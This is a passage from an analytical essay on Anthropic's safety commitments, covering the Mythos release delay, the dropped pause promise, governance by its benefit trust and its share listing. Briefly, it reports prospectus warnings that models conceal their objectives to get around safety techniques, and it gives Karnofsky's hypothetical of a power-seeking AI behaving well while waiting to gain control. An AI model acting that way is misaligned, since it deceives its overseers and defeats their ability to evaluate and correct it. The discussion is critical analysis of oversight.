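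This is a good use of a lead. For about four months, defenders had a tool that most attackers lacked. If another company had already been selling an equally capable model, attackers could have used that one, and Anthropic's restraint would have protected few people. Being first therefore matters here, though it doesn't for most of the ways a safety-focused company hopes to have influence. It also matters which company is first, because a less careful one might have sold the model straight away.

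But Amodei describes a delay in selling the model. He doesn't say that Anthropic stopped using it internally or slowed work on its successors. A company that keeps a strong model to itself can use it to speed up its own research, so by the end of the delay it may be further ahead than its public releases suggest. Withholding a model from customers protects against hackers, but does much less about the recursive self-improvement that worried Jacob Coxon.

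### What Amodei and Calvin count

Amodei listed the Mythos delay among the choices from the past year that he considers good for safety but disadvantageous to Anthropic. He also listed the company's strict biology filters and its refusal to sell to Chinese-controlled companies. He added that Anthropic had argued for a stronger version of SB 53 than California passed, at a time when supporting AI regulation was politically risky. He said the company had also called for the government to have the power to block models, and had fallen out with the Defense Department over limits on military use. It had also kept supporting controls on chip exports to China, although some of the industry partners it depends on disagree.

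Most of these choices lost Anthropic money or goodwill, but they did not slow it down. The export controls may even protect its lead, since they make it harder for Chinese rivals to get chips. Amodei says he supports them because they would let democracies negotiate safety agreements from a position of strength. He may be sincere, but since the controls also hold back Anthropic's competitors, his support is weak evidence of what the company would give up for safety.

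The first four of the nine items on Calvin's list are ways of going faster: Anthropic has a team designing its own chips, has made deals for $500 billion worth of computing power, uses Claude to lead about a quarter of its AI development tasks, and spends heavily on computing to speed up its own research. Amodei replied that these were ordinary business and came before his call to slow down. That is a reasonable answer to a charge of hypocrisy, but it also means that Anthropic's ordinary business includes using its position to get further ahead.

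Two more items concern rules Anthropic sets for itself, namely the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy and a separate "frontier compliance framework". Calvin said the framework is weaker than the policy and has no binding provisions on how Anthropic uses its models internally. Amodei defended both by saying the company needs flexibility. He accepted more of the criticism of the last three items, which were Anthropic's letter to Congress about misbehaving models, the remark about second place and the draft bill.

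Comparing the choices that slowed Anthropic down with those that sped it up is more useful than comparing the lengths of the two lists, and the Mythos delay is one of the few that slowed it down. Ten days after Amodei called for a slower pace in September, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5. Dagens PS's *Anthropics prospekt innehåller både risker och krav på nya modeller* reports the company's explanation that the call concerned models able to automate AI research fully, and that current models are not in that class. On this reasoning, Anthropic can keep racing until such a model is close, and it will usually be the first to know when one is.

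Anthropic's decision in late November to delay training its next model is the closest it has come to using a lead to slow development. The decision was a surprise because a month earlier, as thezvi noted in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the company had told investors that it would admit embedded evaluators unilaterally but that the rest of the pacing plan had to apply across the industry.

### Where the money for caution comes from

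In July 2025, Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours asked Karnofsky how a company could build some of the world's best models while many of its staff did safety work that its rivals skipped. Karnofsky said he had worried about this and still did, but things had gone better than he expected.

He gave two reasons. First, a company with better staff than its rivals has some slack, which it can use to absorb the safety tax. He said many of Anthropic's best people joined because they wanted to take on that tax, so taking it on helps create the slack. Second, a company can keep the tax small by doing enough work in advance. He compared this to solar power, which needed years of subsidised research before it could compete with coal on its merits.

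Wiblin suggested that competition might get so fierce that Anthropic would have to put nearly all its resources into keeping up. Karnofsky called this "a very strong possibility". He also thought a lead might reinforce itself, so that one company pulled far ahead. He said he did not know whether Anthropic would still be a frontier company in a few years.

So far, lack of money has not been the problem. At the end of June 2026, Anthropic had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments, out of $141 billion raised in total, and thezvi judges it profitable. It has far more financial slack than Karnofsky could have counted on a year earlier.

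Less of that slack seems to go to safety than Karnofsky's account suggests. According to the Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*, Anthropic said that about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research in a sample week in July went to safety work. One week is a small sample, and safety research may need people more than chips, so the share of total effort could be much higher. But the company's share prospectus gives no figure for safety spending and describes the work as "resource-intensive" with unclear returns. If Karnofsky's theory is right, Anthropic should spend more on caution as it gets richer, and yearly figures for safety staff and computing power would show whether it has.

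### The commitment to pause

In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised to pause if it could not make its models safe. This was the part of the policy that would have made it give up a lead, and Anthropic dropped it in February 2026. The new version instead has "Frontier Safety Roadmaps", which are goals that the company publishes and then grades itself against.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that unilateral commitments no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic made the same argument in the policy itself, and some critics accept part of it. Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* calls the reasoning sound. It says this is more worrying than bad faith would have been, because even without anyone lying, the strongest commitment in the industry lasted only until it became a disadvantage.

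Tech Trenches also notes that the company was worth about $4 billion when it made the promise and $380 billion when it dropped it. The article acknowledges that this timing doesn't show that money caused the change. But a promise is most useful when keeping it is expensive, and a pause would have cost the company far more in 2026 than in 2023.

The timing is another difficulty for Kaplan's argument. By Amodei's account, Anthropic had its first Mythos-class models that same month and was several months ahead. Competitors may have been about to pull ahead, but they had not done so yet. Anthropic gave up its promise to pause when a pause was unusually unlikely to make it fall behind. It then used much of the same lead to hold back Mythos, so it was willing to be cautious but wanted to do so by choice rather than because of a promise.

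In its current policy, Anthropic still promises stronger safeguards if it has a clear lead. But leads were short at the end of 2026, so this condition may rarely be met, and Anthropic itself decides whether it is.

Anthropic had loosened a promise before. In 2023 it said it would define the safeguards for its fourth level of danger before any model reached the third. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported in May 2025 that the company had released Claude Opus 4 under third-level protections without fully defining the fourth-level safeguards. A spokesperson called the 2023 policy outdated and pointed to an October 2024 revision. The company later added that it had defined the capabilities that would put a model in the fourth level, though it had not published the detailed warning signs it originally promised.

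Karnofsky had told 80,000 Hours that if you trust an AI company because of one ironclad commitment, you are "setting yourself up for disappointment". He thinks companies are unwise to make such commitments, because circumstances change and a commitment may turn out to be a bad one. He suggests judging a company by all its decisions together, or else not trusting any AI company. His warning was accurate about Anthropic, but his advice leaves people outside the company with nothing definite to hold it to, and they have less time than recruits or investors to study all its decisions.

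### What might make Anthropic stop

Before the interview, Wiblin asked his Twitter followers for questions. The most popular, by a wide margin, was how capable an AI would have to be before Anthropic halted development and called on others to do the same. Karnofsky answered for himself, not for the company.

He said that if a company has a strong case that its AI is not trying to take over and will do more good than harm, he sees no good reason to pause, however capable the AI is. If an AI could do unlimited harm and showed concrete signs of wanting to, he would stop building and turn to safety research.

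The difficult case is one where nobody is sure whether an AI could take over or would want to. In that case, Karnofsky would ask what a pause could achieve. If Anthropic announced that it was stopping because the technology was unsafe, governments might pass serious laws and other companies might stop too, or people might laugh at the "crazy safety doomers" and carry on. He would consult policy experts and people who know the other companies, and he did not think he could name a test result that would settle whether to pause.

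This position is coherent, but it means a halt would depend on a political forecast by people with a lot to lose from halting. The politics have since shifted in favour of a pause. After rival chief executives supported Amodei's call in September 2026, a company that stopped would be less likely to be ridiculed than in 2025.

The technical evidence has become harder to get. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure their alignment "may decline as a result" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). It also said that new models might arrive too quickly for it to evaluate and safeguard them (CBS News, *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*). If that happens, more and more models will fall into Karnofsky's difficult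 case, where nobody can be sure what their objectives are.

Elsewhere in the interview, Karnofsky himself gave a reason to expect this. He said the best strategy for an AI that wanted power might be to do nothing wrong and wait while people put it in charge of more and more. A company that stops only when it sees concrete signs of bad intent would never stop for such an AI.

*What could be more topical on the EAF*, a critical essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that Anthropic's culture and its need to keep staff put pressure on it to appear to follow its values, but that it is "very unclear what they would do when it matters most". The essay urges employees to ask the leadership about this. They could start with Karnofsky's difficult case and ask who would make the decision and what evidence would be enough.

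### Who can hold Anthropic to its purpose

Even if Anthropic's promises can change, its legal structure might still hold it to its aim. As a public benefit corporation, it has to balance its shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people its conduct affects, and its stated purpose. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed before selling shares to the public, gives that purpose as developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity".

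In Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, Berkeley law professor Stavros Gadinis contrasted public benefit corporations with Twitter, which was an ordinary company. In his view, Twitter's directors had to accept Elon Musk's very high offer even if they thought he would run the platform badly, while a public benefit corporation's directors could have taken that into account.

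But the law permits caution and does little to require it. According to CNA's *What is a public benefit corporation, the Anthropic legal structure?*, such a company must report on its progress at least every two years, but no independent auditor has to check the report. Anthropic says its directors are protected from liability if they make an informed and disinterested decision that considers all three interests. A board could therefore weigh those interests, release a risky model, and still comply with the law.

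OpenAI's rules are stricter on paper than Anthropic's. OpenAI's certificate of incorporation requires its board to consider only the company's mission, not its shareholders' interests, on questions of safety and security. Anthropic's directors have to balance the mission against shareholders' interests even on those questions.

Anthropic's more unusual safeguard is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company. The trust can elect and remove a majority of the board. It can't dismiss the chief executive directly, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out, but a board it had chosen could.

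The trust's majority on Anthropic's board is less secure than it sounds. Head Topics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust* explains that the trust elects three of the seven directors and shareholders elect three. The trust nominates the seventh, who may hold the deciding vote, but the board's nominating committee must consent to that director's appointment or removal. The founders will probably control this committee, and Anthropic has put its president, Daniela Amodei, on it. So in a dispute with the founders, the trust can count on only three of the seven votes.

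Neil "Buddy" Shah, a global health leader, chairs the trust. The board's safety and risk committee consists of the head of the drug company Novartis and a former Trump White House official, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. Both have experience running large organisations, but neither made a career in AI safety. thezvi concludes that the trust looks like a body for good corporate governance, not AI safety.

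OpenAI's history suggests that formal power may not be enough. Its board used its legal right to dismiss Altman in November 2023, but Microsoft, other investors and staff who owned valuable shares pressed for his return, and he was back within five days. TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes* reported in 2024 that Anthropic's general counsel had told worried investors and customers that the same thing could not happen there. He meant to reassure them that the company was stable, but his answer may be less reassuring to people who want the trust to be able to overrule the company's leaders.

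### What the stock market listing changes

Anthropic designed its November share sale so that the buyers would have little control over the company.

| Who | What they can decide |
|---|---|
| The seven co-founders | 50.1% of the votes on general matters, including the election of three directors |
| Holders of ordinary shares, including the public | The other 49.9% of those votes |
| The Long-Term Benefit Trust | The election of three directors and the nomination of a seventh |
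| Employees other than the founders | A limited number of special matters |
| Business partners such as Google and Amazon | Almost nothing |

The founders vote their 50.1% as a block, so any four of the seven can direct it, according to Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live*. Thezvi writes that the founders and employees together can also overrule the trust.

This structure protects cautious founders very well. If they decided to delay a model for a year, public shareholders could not vote them out. Shareholders would also struggle to claim that Anthropic had misled them. Anthropic warned in the filing that its structure could lead to decisions that conflict with their financial interests, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*. The structure does much less to protect the public from founders who aren't cautious enough, because in practice four people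 will decide how careful Anthropic is.

The listing gives critics a new way to challenge the company, because anyone can now buy its shares. Shareholders can sue a public benefit corporation's board for neglecting its purpose if they hold at least $2 million worth of stock, individually or as a group. Such a lawsuit would be hard to win, since courts have decided very few cases of this kind and the law gives directors a lot of discretion.

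Shareholders without votes can still put pressure on the company by selling. Anthropic depends heavily on new releases. Models less than six months old brought in more than 80% of its revenue in a recent quarter, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. A pause would cost less revenue than that figure suggests, because many customers who moved to the newest Claude might otherwise have stayed with an older one. But many of Anthropic's largest customers have no long contract, and two of them brought in nearly a quarter of its revenue in 2025.

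Anthropic has also promised to pay for computing power whether or not it uses it. thezvi quotes an estimate of around $450 billion over seven to ten years. If Anthropic paid this in equal instalments, the money it held in June would cover two or three years of payments, leaving aside its other costs, and it has since raised another $81 billion. It could therefore afford to pause for several months. A pause of several years would be much harder to afford, and each new computing contract makes stopping more expensive.

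The biggest conflict between the listing and Anthropic's purpose may be in its business plan. thezvi reads the filing as saying that Anthropic intends to have its models improve their successors, and that it will lose to its rivals if it fails to do so. Hubinger and Coxon fear this development most, and Amodei wants governments to slow it down. Investors have now bought shares after Anthropic told them it needs to achieve this.
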